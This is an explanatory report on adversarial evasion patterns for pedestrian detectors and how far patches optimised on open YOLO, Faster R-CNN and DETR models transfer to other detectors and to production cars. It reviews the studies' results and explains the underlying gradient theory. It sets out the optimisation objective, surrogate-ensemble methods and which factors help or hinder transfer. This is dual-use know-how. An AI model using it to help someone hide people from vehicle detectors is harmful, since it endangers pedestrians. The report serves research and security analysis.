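# Do attacks that fool one pedestrian detector also fool commercial self-driving systems?

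## Pedestrian detectors, evasion patterns and the meaning of transfer

Cars that brake or steer by themselves have to locate the people around them, and nearly all use cameras for at least part of that job. A detector is the software that finds people in the camera image. It is a neural network that returns boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence score. Since 2019 researchers have shown that a printed pattern can make a detector miss the person carrying or wearing it. Almost all of this evidence comes from open detectors, whose code and trained weights anyone can download, while carmakers keep theirs secret. Showing that the effect exists therefore doesn't establish how much of it carries over to a production car, meaning a car on sale to the public with its maker's own closed software.

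### How a detector turns an image into boxes

A detector generates far more boxes than there are objects, scores each one and discards most of them. Early work on hiding people from detectors started from YOLOv2, an early member of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how YOLOv2 reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the original, with five candidate boxes in each cell. A 416 × 416 pixel image therefore yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates. Each candidate has a position, a width, a height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class. Multiplying the objectness score by the "person" score gives the confidence that the box contains a person.

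Several candidate boxes usually cover the same pedestrian. Most detectors of this type therefore apply a step called non-maximum suppression. The review *YOLO26* (2025) explains that this step keeps the boxes with the highest confidence and filters out the duplicates.

The detector then discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold, so the rest of the system never receives them. An attacker therefore does not need to push a score to zero. A pattern that lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.45 hides the pedestrian at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.4. A low threshold makes hiding harder but lets through more false boxes, which can make a car brake for nothing. Each maker sets its threshold privately, so an outsider who knew everything else about a car's detector would still be unsure how far a score had to fall.

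YOLO models are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes across the whole image in a single pass. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector of the same name that works in two stages. The first network slides over a compressed version of the image and, at each of roughly 2,400 positions, scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes on how likely each is to contain an object of any class. Of these roughly 21,600 boxes, about 300 go forward as proposals. A second network then classifies each proposal and adjusts its edges.

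*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced the third design, DETR. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and starts from a fixed set of learned "object queries", 100 in the standard configuration. The network relates the queries to one another and to the whole image, then outputs all its predictions in parallel. Training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, and the surplus queries learn to return "no object" (*Object Detection with Transformers*, a 2023 review), so DETR needs no non-maximum suppression.

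These differences matter to an attacker because detectors identify a person in the same photograph in different ways. To fool a one-stage detector, a pattern has to weaken every strong candidate detection on the body, because if it removes only the strongest, the next strongest replaces it. A pattern can fool a two-stage detector at either stage, by preventing the proposal or by causing a misclassification. Detectors in the same family can also work differently. The latest YOLO generation, which Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, drops non-maximum suppression by default and shares little with the YOLOv2 of the early attacks beyond detecting objects in one pass. Jocher and his co-authors, who work for the company that publishes these models, also call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. Even if that is right, it does not establish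 which detector any particular car uses.

### Evasion patterns and how researchers score them

An evasion pattern is a printed patch, garment or sticker optimised to make a detector miss the object carrying it. The basic method is to keep the detector's weights fixed, rather than adjusting them as in training, and change the printed image until the detector's score for the object falls.

This is a hiding attack, in which a real object goes undetected. An appearing attack makes the system detect an object that is not there, such as a stop sign on an empty roadside. The hiding attack is the dangerous one for a pedestrian, though an appearing attack may cause needless braking, which has its own dangers.

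The attacker optimises a pattern on a surrogate detector and then tries it against a target detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and architecture, so the surrogate and target can be the same network. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. *AdvReal* (2025), a study of adversarial clothing led from Beihang University in Beijing, describes the black-box attacker as someone who can still submit inputs and observe outputs. With enough attempts, such an attacker can tune a pattern to the target without seeing its weights. Transfer is the success of a pattern against a target that was not used to make it. It requires neither the target's weights nor the ability to query it beforehand, so it would matter most to someone who hoped to print a pattern at home and walk in front of an unfamiliar car.

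Thys and his colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium believed they were the first to try this kind of attack on people. Earlier physical attacks had mostly targeted stop signs, which all look alike, while pedestrians vary in clothing, build and pose. The team had surveillance cameras in mind rather than cars. They made a square patch, about 40 cm across, to hold in front of the body, and tested several versions by digitally adding them to the test photographs in Inria, a public set of pedestrian images. They measured recall, the share of people YOLOv2 still found at a threshold of 0.4.

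| What covered part of the person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| A patch of random noise | 87.14% |
| Patch optimised against the "person" score alone | 77.58% |
| Patch optimised against both scores together | 39.31% |
| Patch optimised against objectness alone | 26.46% |

The 100% score is true by construction, because YOLOv2 supplied the labels for where the people were. The noise patch is a better baseline. It lowered the score by about 13 points, and optimising the patch lowered it by a further 61. Both figures are for patches pasted into photographs. For the printed patch, the paper provides video footage and reports that it worked "quite well", but gives no count of successes. It also notes that holding the patch in the right position seemed to matter.

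Thys and colleagues wrote that their patches "do not transfer well" to completely different architectures such as Faster R-CNN, though they gave no figure. They also noticed that a patch aimed partly at the class score resembled a teddy bear, one of the classes in YOLOv2's training data, and reasoned that such a patch would work less well on a detector that had not been trained on that class. Peng (2019), reporting for the technology site Synced, found a website selling T-shirts with the patch less than a week after the paper appeared. He also quoted David Ha, then a researcher at Google, who warned that the shirt would be useless against any system not running a variant of YOLOv2. This was a prediction rather than a test result, but it was consistent with what Thys and colleagues had reported.

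Later studies mostly use two other measures. One is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. It depends on what counts as a trial, which can be one person in one photograph, one frame of video, or one complete drive towards a dummy. If a pattern hides a dummy in 60% of the frames but the car still brakes, the success rate is 60% when each frame is a trial and zero when each drive is. The rate also varies with distance. *AdvReal* reports an average success rate of 70.13% against the detector YOLOv12 in physical tests, and averages above 90% for frontal and oblique views at four metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers four metres in less than 0.3 seconds, so a pattern that started working only at that distance would be too late to affect most braking decisions.

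Average precision takes in every threshold at once. It rests on two quantities:

- precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes the detector returns
- recall = objects found ÷ objects present

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots one against the other, and a perfect score is 1 (or 100%). Mean average precision, or mAP, averages this over all classes. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) cites patches trained on YOLO that cut its mAP from 65.70% to 0.02%. However, average precision falls when a detector returns spurious boxes as well as when it misses real objects. It also summarises performance across many thresholds, while a car uses only the one its maker chose. A drop in average precision is therefore not a measure of the share of pedestrians hidden.

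### One pattern for many detectors, or one procedure for each

Two claims about these attacks are often confused. One is that a single finished pattern fools many detectors. The other is that the same procedure, rerun with access to each detector, produces a pattern that fools that detector. The second claim is much weaker because it allows a different pattern for each detector.

Transfer means that a pattern designed on one detector, the surrogate, also fools a different one, the target. A procedure can produce a working pattern for every detector it is run on, even if those patterns almost never transfer. Its success across detectors still matters, because it suggests that the weakness is general to this kind of network and not a quirk of one model. But it doesn't give an attacker a way to fool a production car unless they can obtain the car's detector or test against it repeatedly.

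An attacker may optimise one pattern against several detectors together, and the pattern may fool them all. This can easily be mistaken for transfer, but the attacker used every one of those detectors to make the pattern. Only a test on a detector that the attacker did not use can show whether the pattern transfers.

A project called noRecognition shows how the two claims get confused in public. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, unveiled it at the hacker conference Def Con on 7 August 2026, together with a crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing. *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026) reports his claim that he had beaten every model he had tested, and quotes him as saying that "the search now is finding that one pattern that works across many models". By his own account, he has a repeatable procedure for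 beating individual models but has not yet found a pattern that transfers across many of them.

TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the project had produced "patterns that can defeat all 11" open-source detection algorithms tested, which could be misread to mean that each pattern defeats all eleven. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, was more exact, citing the project's own admission that no single pattern yet reliably fools all of them.

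All of this remains Swearingen's own claim, and Centrum.cz notes that no independent audit or raw logs have appeared. The one public physical test used a Toyota Yaris covered in a pattern and a single roadside camera from Flock, a company that sells licence-plate readers. It did not involve a driving system. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), posted the day before the Def Con presentation, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that there is no reason to trust such clothing without serious testing, and that even a tested design may stop working when the software changes. The same could happen to patterns meant to fool cars, since many cars receive software updates after sale.

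### From the surrogate to the brakes

The term "commercial self-driving system" covers very different products. Some driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's, work mainly or only from cameras and leave a human responsible for the driving. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when a collision is imminent, is fitted to far more cars. Some versions use a camera alone, and others add a forward radar. Robotaxis such as Waymo's carry cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A pattern printed on a shirt changes the colours a camera records but not the shape of the body, so the problem it poses depends on which sensors a system uses.

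In each of them the detector is only one part of the driving stack, which is all the software from the sensors to the brakes and steering. Fooling the detector in single frames is model-level success. Changing what the whole system displays or does is system-level success, and a pedestrian's safety depends on the latter. Between the surrogate on a researcher's computer and a car that fails to brake, a pattern has to survive the following steps:

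1. **New images.** It must work on people, poses and backgrounds that played no part in its making, still against the surrogate.
2. **Printing.** Ink, fabric and folds alter the pattern. *AdvReal* cautions that success in simple digital simulation need not carry over to the physical world.
3. **The car's camera.** The pattern has to remain effective at the distances, angles and light levels of real traffic, and through a lens and image processing that the attacker did not choose.
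4. **The maker's detector.** This is transfer proper: an unknown architecture, unknown training data and an unknown threshold.
5. **Time.** One missed frame is seldom enough, because driving software commonly tracks objects from frame to frame.
6. **Other sensors.** Where the car has radar or lidar, the system must also fail to act on what they register.
7. **The braking decision.** The failure has to last until the car can no longer stop in time, and in a car with a driver, the driver must fail to brake too.

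## Why a pattern made for one detector can fool another

An attacker optimises a pattern using only a surrogate detector. If the pattern also fools a target with different weights, the two networks must respond to it in similar ways. A short calculation shows how similar the responses have to be, and researchers have proposed several explanations for the similarity. Most of the evidence for those explanations comes from networks much smaller than a pedestrian detector, on tasks such as telling handwritten digits apart.

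### What the attacker minimises

The attacker looks for the pattern that gives the lowest person score on average, over many photographs and many viewing conditions:

best pattern = the p that minimises E[ s( A(x, p, t) ) ]

Here x is a photograph of a person, and t is a random choice of size, angle and light. A places the pattern p on the person under those conditions, s is the surrogate's person score for the resulting image, and E is the average over x and t. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets up its attack on road-scene detectors in much the same way.

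A printed pattern never appears to a camera exactly as its designer drew it, so the designer optimises its average performance over thousands of random variations. This keeps the pattern from depending on accidental details of a single photograph. Averaging helps much less when the detector changes than when the scene does, because every variation is still run through the same surrogate detector.

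Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that lowering the confidence of the boxes that fit a pedestrian well can let looser boxes through, and a car would still slow down for those. For the score s, they therefore multiply each box's confidence by its overlap with the pedestrian and minimise the product. In a pilot test, minimising the overlap alone failed to hide a person even in a single image.

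The attacker lowers the score using the surrogate's gradient, which gives the rate at which the score would rise if each colour value in the pattern increased slightly. The attacker changes the values in the opposite direction and repeats this step until the score stops falling. Calculating a gradient requires the detector's weights. The attacker doesn't have the target's weights, so transfer depends on how well the surrogate's gradient substitutes for the target's.

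### How much of the effect carries over

A gradient has a direction, which is the combination of changes that raises the score fastest, and a length, which is how fast the score rises. Suppose the attacker makes a small change of size e, directly against the surrogate's gradient. The surrogate's score falls by e times the length of its own gradient. The target's gradient usually points somewhere else, so only the part of the change that lies along it has any effect:

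fall in the target's score ≈ e × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the target's score falls as fast as a change of that size can make it fall. If they are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the target's score stays where it was.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* for a classifier's loss, an error measure that the attacker tries to raise. In their version, the cosine equals the effect of the transferred change divided by the effect of an equally large change designed on the target itself. An attacker with a cosine of 0.3 gets 30% of the effect that white-box access would have given.

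Suppose two detectors both score a pedestrian 0.90 and report a person at 0.50 or above, and e times the gradient's length is 0.60 for both. The surrogate's score falls from 0.90 to 0.30, so it misses the person. At a cosine of 0.3, the target's score falls by 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.18, to 0.72, so it still detects the person. The target misses the person only if its score falls by more than 0.40, which requires a cosine above 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or two thirds (an angle of less than about 48 degrees). At a cosine of 0.6, the attack keeps 60% of its effect, but the target still detects the person with a score of 0.54.

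The target's threshold and the length of its gradient matter as much as the angle. If the threshold were 0.40, the attacker would need a cosine above five sixths. With the original threshold but a gradient twice as long, a cosine above one third would be enough. Some targets are therefore easy to fool with a pattern made on almost any surrogate, because small changes in the image change their scores a lot.

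The attacker could also make a bigger change. At a cosine of 0.3, e times the gradient's length would have to exceed 1.33. But the same formula would then put the surrogate's score at −0.43, and scores cannot go below zero. The formula holds only while the change is small enough for both gradients to stay roughly constant. A large patch is too big a change because it replaces part of a person's clothing with very different colours. Both gradients change direction as the pattern develops, and scores level off as they approach zero. Once the strongest candidate box weakens, another box, with its own gradient, takes its place. A cosine measured at the start may therefore be of little use in predicting the final result.

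Measured cosines also look too small to explain the transfer that researchers observe. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that ordinary image models typically show negligible gradient alignment with one another. Alignment that small can still be far above chance. A pattern of 300 × 300 pixels in three colours has 270,000 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of around 0.002. A cosine of 0.05 would be about 25 times that, but still far below the two thirds in the example.

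The cosine measure may explain part of the discrepancy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) criticizes taking the cosine over the whole image because this counts every pixel as active, including those that a hardened network largely ignores. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) tested attacks on radar-signal classifiers and found that the method with the best-aligned gradients did not transfer best. The cosine predicts the effect of one small step well but is less reliable for predicting which finished pattern will transfer.

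### Where the similarity comes from

Demontis and her colleagues tested their formula on handwritten digits and Android malware, using several types of classifier, the largest of which were small neural networks. They trained surrogates and targets on separate samples of the same kind of data. The better a surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack, and the correlation was statistically significant.

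Demontis and colleagues also found that attacks transferred better from simpler surrogates, meaning models whose training penalises complicated solutions so that the score changes smoothly as the input changes. A complex model's score has many small dips that depend on the examples in its training set. An attack that ends up in one of those dips works on that model but may fail even on a second copy trained on different examples. For the digits, surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. They warn that complexity can be compared only between models of the same type, so their result does not imply that a small YOLO model makes a better surrogate than a large DETR.

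Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many different ways there are to fool the same network. They counted perpendicular directions in which changing the input is enough to change the network's answer. In the linear picture, if an attack needs a fraction α of the largest possible effect, there are at most 1/α² such directions, rounded down. The surrogate in the example has to lose 0.40 out of a possible 0.60, which allows up to two. If the attacker needs only a tenth of the possible effect, there can be up to a hundred. A network that is easier to fool therefore has more independent directions that fool it, which makes it more likely that a second network shares some of them.

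In their experiment on digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 such directions per image on one simple network, of which 24.87 also fooled a second. For convolutional networks, the type behind most camera-based detectors, the average was 15.18 directions on the first network, of which only 2.24 also fooled the second. Still, random mixtures of the directions found on the first convolutional network fooled the second 63% of the time.

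The same paper measured how far an image has to move before each network changes its answer. In one comparison, the average distance was 1.64 units in the adversarial direction, and the points at which the two networks changed their answers were only 0.32 units apart. Training the target to resist attacks widened the gap to 0.63, but the attack could move the image up to 5 units, which was easily enough to cross both points. This may help explain why strong patterns transfer even when the cosines are low, since a pattern that moves the image well past the surrogate's limit can also pass the target's.

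Attacks don't always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that the relation between the two pixels revealed the digit. A simple linear model could not use this clue, while a slightly richer model relied on it. On the original images, attacks had transferred between the two types of model more than 60% of the time. On the altered images, both models were still easy to fool, but the attack on each failed on the other. Similarly, two detectors that rely on different evidence could both be easy to fool without any single attack working on both.

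In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that separately trained networks rely on the same evidence because of their training data. In their account, photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict what is in them, but that people don't use and that tiny changes can reverse. Training rewards whatever predicts the label, so networks learn these patterns alongside legs and faces. Two networks trained on similar photographs will tend to learn the same ones.

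Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image very slightly until an existing network assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. When the wrong class was chosen at random, a new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly. In a stricter version, they relabelled all images of a class as the same wrong class, so anything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. Only the faint changes could have taught the network to classify normal images, so they must have carried real information about the classes.

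Ilyas and colleagues then trained five types of network on such relabelled images. Attacks made on the original network most often fooled the types that had learned most from these images. This is fairly direct evidence that shared features cause attacks to transfer, at least for faint changes to small pictures. The researchers add that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built attacks that exploit no such features and do not transfer.

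The three accounts are compatible. Common features in the data would give separately trained networks similar gradients, and therefore shared directions of attack. The networks don't seem to need similar weights for this to happen, since the survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) cites a finding that models trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, have dissimilar weights.

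Unlike these laboratory attacks, evasion patterns are visible to anyone. The patch by Thys and colleagues came to resemble a teddy bear, which suggests that a large pattern can also use features that people recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that these features are entangled with the ones people don't recognise, so a change that looks like noise may still be related to a meaningful shape. If so, shared features would also explain why a patch made for one detector can fool another, but the experiment with relabelled images doesn't test that.

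### What object detectors add

Recent studies of object detectors mostly measure transfer first and explain it afterwards. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors mounted on roadside infrastructure, found strong transfer within the YOLO family and a sharp drop from YOLO to the two-stage Faster R-CNN. It also found that patches transferred much better from a variant of DETR to YOLO detectors, with success rates of about 74%, than in the other direction, where the rates ranged from 16% to 62%.

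The angle between two gradients is the same from either side, so alignment alone cannot produce such an asymmetry. Differences in gradient length, in the surrogate's smoothness or in how far each score has to fall could. *AdvSerial* attributes it to mismatched training objectives and detection heads, the last layers of a detector, which turn features into boxes and scores. That explanation is plausible but inferred from the pattern of results. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also credits features that YOLO versions share, yet it reports strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions. The choice of detectors evidently doesn't determine the outcome alone, and how the attacker makes the pattern probably matters too.

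*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) comes closer to a test. It tries patches on 21 ordinary YOLO models, including patches optimised on detectors that had already been trained against earlier ones. In some of the set-ups, patches from later rounds transferred less well. The paper suggests that a hardened detector's internal activations, the values it computes from an image, become less and less like those of ordinary detectors. That fits the idea of shared features, but second-round patches transferred clearly better than first-round ones in the same set-ups, which this explanation doesn't account for.

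The design of the task can also create a shared weakness. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacks detectors that combine an ordinary image with an infrared one. A patch made on a version of YOLOv8 succeeded in 88.86% of cases on that detector and 90.61% on a different one, C2Former. According to the paper, this is because all such detectors rely on the two images matching, and the patch disrupts the match. The patch succeeded in only 59.26% of cases on a third detector, so the weakness doesn't affect every design equally.

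### Optimising on several surrogates

An attacker with several surrogate detectors can minimise their average score. A change that lowers every surrogate's score reduces this average more than a change that lowers only one score by a similar amount. The surrogates are like training examples in ordinary machine learning, and the unseen target is like a test example.

The earlier example shows both the benefit and its limit. Suppose that every detector's gradient is the sum of a part common to all detectors and a private part, that the private parts are all at right angles to one another and to the common part, and that any two gradients have a cosine of 0.3. Averaging over surrogates shrinks the private parts and leaves the common part alone. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the target's is then:

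| Number of surrogates | Cosine with the target | Target's score (from 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The first few surrogates help most. Even an unlimited number would leave this target's score above its threshold of 0.50, because part of the target's gradient is unique to it. Real gradients are messier than the ones in this example, but the diminishing returns don't depend on the exact figures.

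Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, develop a general theory of transfer by comparing an attack's average effect on the surrogates used to make it with its average effect on all the models it might be used against. If the two averages are close for every possible attack, optimising on the surrogates comes close to the best transfer achievable. Their analysis, supported by experiments on 54 models, suggests using more surrogates, more varied ones and, where the attack overfits, simpler ones. They also show that an attacker can't maximise both the effect on the surrogates and the variety among them. The theory treats the surrogates as samples from the population to which the target belongs, but several open detectors trained on the same public photographs may be a poor sample of a population that includes a carmaker's detector.

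A pattern can overfit to the surrogates in two ways. If they are all YOLO models, they share that family's quirks, and the pattern will exploit those as readily as more general weaknesses. A pattern can also combine a separate attack for each surrogate, which fools all of them without containing anything likely to work on a new target. When Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits, the only way to fool both models was to add the two attacks together.

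Zhu and colleagues optimised patches on different combinations of the object detectors YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD (a one-stage detector, like YOLOv5). They then measured the detectors' mean average precision on a public set of everyday photographs. A lower score means a stronger attack.

| Surrogates | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain grey patch) | 58.89% | 46.95% | 56.89% |
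| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09% | 33.87% (unseen) | 21.00% |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15% (unseen) | 28.30% | 29.03% |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61% | 29.27% | 32.08% (unseen) |
| All three | 22.91% | 29.40% | 30.65% |

The patches clearly transferred, since every unseen detector did much worse with them than with a grey patch. Adding the unseen detector to the surrogates lowered its figure by a further 1.4 to 5.2 points, which is roughly what the attacker loses by not having it. Adding a surrogate can also weaken the attack on the others. SSD's figure fell to 21.00% when the patch was made on SSD and YOLOv5, but only to 30.65% when Faster R-CNN was added. Zhu and colleagues adjust the weight of each surrogate during optimisation so that none dominates, and report that the attack weakens slightly without this. YOLOv5 did worse with a patch made on Faster R-CNN and SSD than with one made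 on YOLOv5 and SSD, which is hard to explain.

### What should help or hinder transfer to a carmaker's detector

An outsider cannot calculate the cosine for a production car, because that takes the target's gradient. Researchers can instead vary a detector's properties one at a time to see which ones affect transfer. The best controlled study of this kind is on a different task, deepfake detection. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 networks to tell genuine faces from manipulated ones, combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They then tested attacks made on each network against all the others, and measured the share of manipulated images that the target caught before the attack but passed as genuine after it.

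The average success rate was 7.21% with one attack method and 19.52% with another that averages over small random rotations, shifts and changes of size, much as patch attacks do. The rate rose to 64.48% if the attacker could use hindsight to pick the best surrogate and method for each image, even when no surrogate had the target's architecture or full training data. That is an upper bound that someone wearing a single printed pattern could not expect to reach, but it shows that a few surrogates can work very well even when the average is low.

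Training data should make a considerable difference to whether a pattern that fools one detector also fools another. With the second attack method, sharing the training data raised success by 19 percentage points. A pattern made using public detectors should therefore be less likely to fool a detector that a carmaker trained on its own recordings and labels. This protection is unlikely to be complete, because pedestrians look much alike in anyone's recordings, so the detectors probably still learn some of the same features.

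Attacks should transfer better between detectors that share a backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. In the study by Mamede and colleagues, an identical backbone added 22 points with the first method, and the same kind of pretraining added 21 points with the second. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) found that, for models that control robots, patches transferred much better from a model with the same visual encoder as the target than from one that shared only its language component. A maker that retrains a public, pretrained backbone may therefore keep some of the weaknesses that outsiders can study.

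Input resolution is a practical obstacle. According to Cao and colleagues, patches made on images of about 600 pixels perform poorly on driving images of 1,200 pixels or more, where pedestrians take up a smaller part of the picture. An attacker can recover some of the loss by keeping people at a realistic size during optimisation. With this method and their revised score, Cao and colleagues reached success rates of up to 54% on unseen sets of images, counting an image as a success if at least one pedestrian in it had no detection box touching them.

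Camera processing hinders the attacker in a similar way. Zhu and colleagues treat resizing and colour normalisation as the first stage of the detector itself, and in a car the lens, exposure control and any compression come before that. Each can blur or recolour a pattern's fine detail. Randomly varying the lighting during optimisation accounts for some of these changes, but an attacker who has never seen the car's raw images must guess the rest. Coarse, high-contrast patterns should lose less detail than fine ones.

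Video is the factor with the least evidence. All the pedestrian-patch experiments described above optimise the pattern on single images. A network that processes several frames at once can also use a person's movement, which a printed pattern hardly changes. The pattern also has to keep working as its size and angle shift between frames. Both effects should lower transfer from a single-image surrogate. However, if the maker's network extracts features from each frame separately before combining them, a weakness in that first stage could affect every frame in the same way.

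## Measured transfer between person detectors

Five studies published since 2025 measure transfer between open person detectors, with conflicting results. One found that patterns made on YOLO detectors often have no effect on Faster R-CNN, while others found that patterns transfer between these two designs with little loss of effectiveness. The studies' percentages can't be compared directly because they use different definitions of success and different pattern placements, and not all include an ordinary pattern for comparison.

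### Transfer within and between families

*AdvSerial*, published in July 2026, has the widest spread of results. A team led from Beihang University dressed computer-generated people in patterned clothing, placed them in scenes from roadside cameras and rendered them as a camera above the road would see them. Each trial was a single image, and an attack succeeded if the detector returned no "person" box that scored above 0.5 and overlapped the person's true box by more than 0.5. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

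| Pattern made on | Target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| DETR-type detector | YOLO detectors | 74.10–74.67% |
| YOLO detectors | DETR-type detector | 16.19–61.90% |
| YOLO detectors | Faster R-CNN | 3.81–29.90% |
| Nothing (white, grey or random noise) | YOLOv2 | 13.33–16.95% |
| Nothing (white, grey or random noise) | Faster R-CNN | 5.52–6.29% |

A pattern made on YOLOv2 itself succeeded against that detector in 89.71% of images, so an attacker who had only YOLOv5 lost less than three percentage points. Against Faster R-CNN, the weakest YOLO pattern did no better than plain grey clothing, and the strongest did about 24 percentage points better than the clothing.

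Faster R-CNN's two-stage design may explain the drop, because optimising a pattern on YOLO does not ensure that it fools either stage. But *AdvSerial* does not vary one design feature at a time, so its tests cannot confirm this.

The asymmetry between YOLO and the DETR-type detector probably arises partly because the YOLO detectors are easier to fool. YOLOv2 misses people in plain clothing two to three times as often as Faster R-CNN does, which suggests that it is an easy target for patterns made with any surrogate. In outdoor tests with printed clothing under good light, the DETR-type detector and Faster R-CNN also stayed more reliable at close range than the YOLO detectors did. Network size does not fully explain the asymmetry, because YOLOv3 needs more computation per image than the DETR-type detector, yet patterns made with the DETR-type detector fooled YOLOv3 as readily as they fooled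 the small YOLO models. The choice of surrogate also matters, since success against the DETR-type detector varied by 46 points depending on which YOLO model the attacker used.

The paper's comparison of surrogates gives the range of 3.81% to 29.90%, which is hard to reconcile with a separate table that lists 79.24% against Faster R-CNN for a pattern made on YOLOv2. Seven older patterns in that table, also made on YOLOv2, reached between 20.38% and 30.29%, which fits the lower range. The 79.24% figure may belong to a pattern made on Faster R-CNN itself, and it is poor evidence of transfer until someone reproduces it.

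Transfer within the YOLO family also has limits. The team tested its YOLOv2 pattern on the smallest versions of three newer models. YOLOv8 still detected 63.81% of the people and YOLOv10 detected 67.05%, but YOLOv12 detected 92.38%. YOLOv12 appeared eight years after YOLOv2, and belonging to the same family is a weak guide to whether an attack transfers across such a gap.

### Studies that report strong transfer

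The other four studies give a more favourable picture of transfer, but they set up their tests differently.

| Study | Surrogates per pattern | Position of the pattern | Measure of success | Unoptimised controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvSerial* | One | Clothing on rendered people, seen from above | Person has no correct box | White, grey, noise |
| Cao and colleagues | One | Pasted onto every person in a photograph | At least one person in the image has no box touching them | Random patch |
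| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | One | Pasted onto people in photographs | Fall in average precision | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two or three | Pasted onto every detected object | Fall in mean average precision, all classes | White, grey, noise |
| *AdvReal* | One | Clothing, rendered and printed | Person has no correct box | White, grey, noise |

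Cao and colleagues provide the most useful data for drivers and pedestrians, because seven of their nine sets of images come from driving. Two of the researchers work at a laboratory of the Chinese carmaker Changan, but the team attacked only open detectors. The paper covers eleven detectors, and its main table includes eight of them, none newer than YOLOv5. The team made a patch against each of the eight, using only the INRIA photographs, and tested it on all eight with the other sets of images. The percentages below show the share of images in which at least one person disappeared completely from the detector's output.

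| Target | Random patch | Patches made on the seven other detectors | Patch made on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 16.42% | 50.76–67.76% | 71.28% |
| YOLOv3 | 16.99% | 41.29–69.93% | 60.38% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 20.81% | 54.26–85.67% | 75.34% |
| YOLOv4 | 18.22% | 31.20–43.55% | 25.68% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 23.09% | 39.47–66.66% | 68.98% |
| YOLOv5 | 22.14% | 35.60–49.00% | 45.29% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.07% | 31.42–62.83% | 55.99% |
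| SSD | 18.21% | 37.85–60.18% | 51.04% |

Every transferred patch beat the random one, by between 8 and 65 points. This is good evidence that patches transfer between open detectors on driving images, and that how well they transfer depends heavily on the pair. For six of the eight targets, at least one patch made on another detector worked better than the patch made on the target itself. For YOLOv4, all seven did. White-box access to the target should give an attacker the best results, so these patches must be some way short of the strongest the method could produce.

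The sharp drop between YOLO and Faster R-CNN is largely absent from Cao and colleagues' results. A patch made on YOLOv2 succeeded in 47.46% of images on Faster R-CNN, and one made on Faster R-CNN succeeded in 53.68% on YOLOv2. Between YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, the success rates in the two directions were within half a percentage point of each other. Cao and colleagues randomly perturb the surrogate and the patch during optimisation, so that one surrogate behaves like several slightly different ones. They also paste a flat patch onto the person, while *AdvSerial* renders folds, body shape and a steep viewing angle. Either difference could explain the better transfer, and no one has tested them separately.

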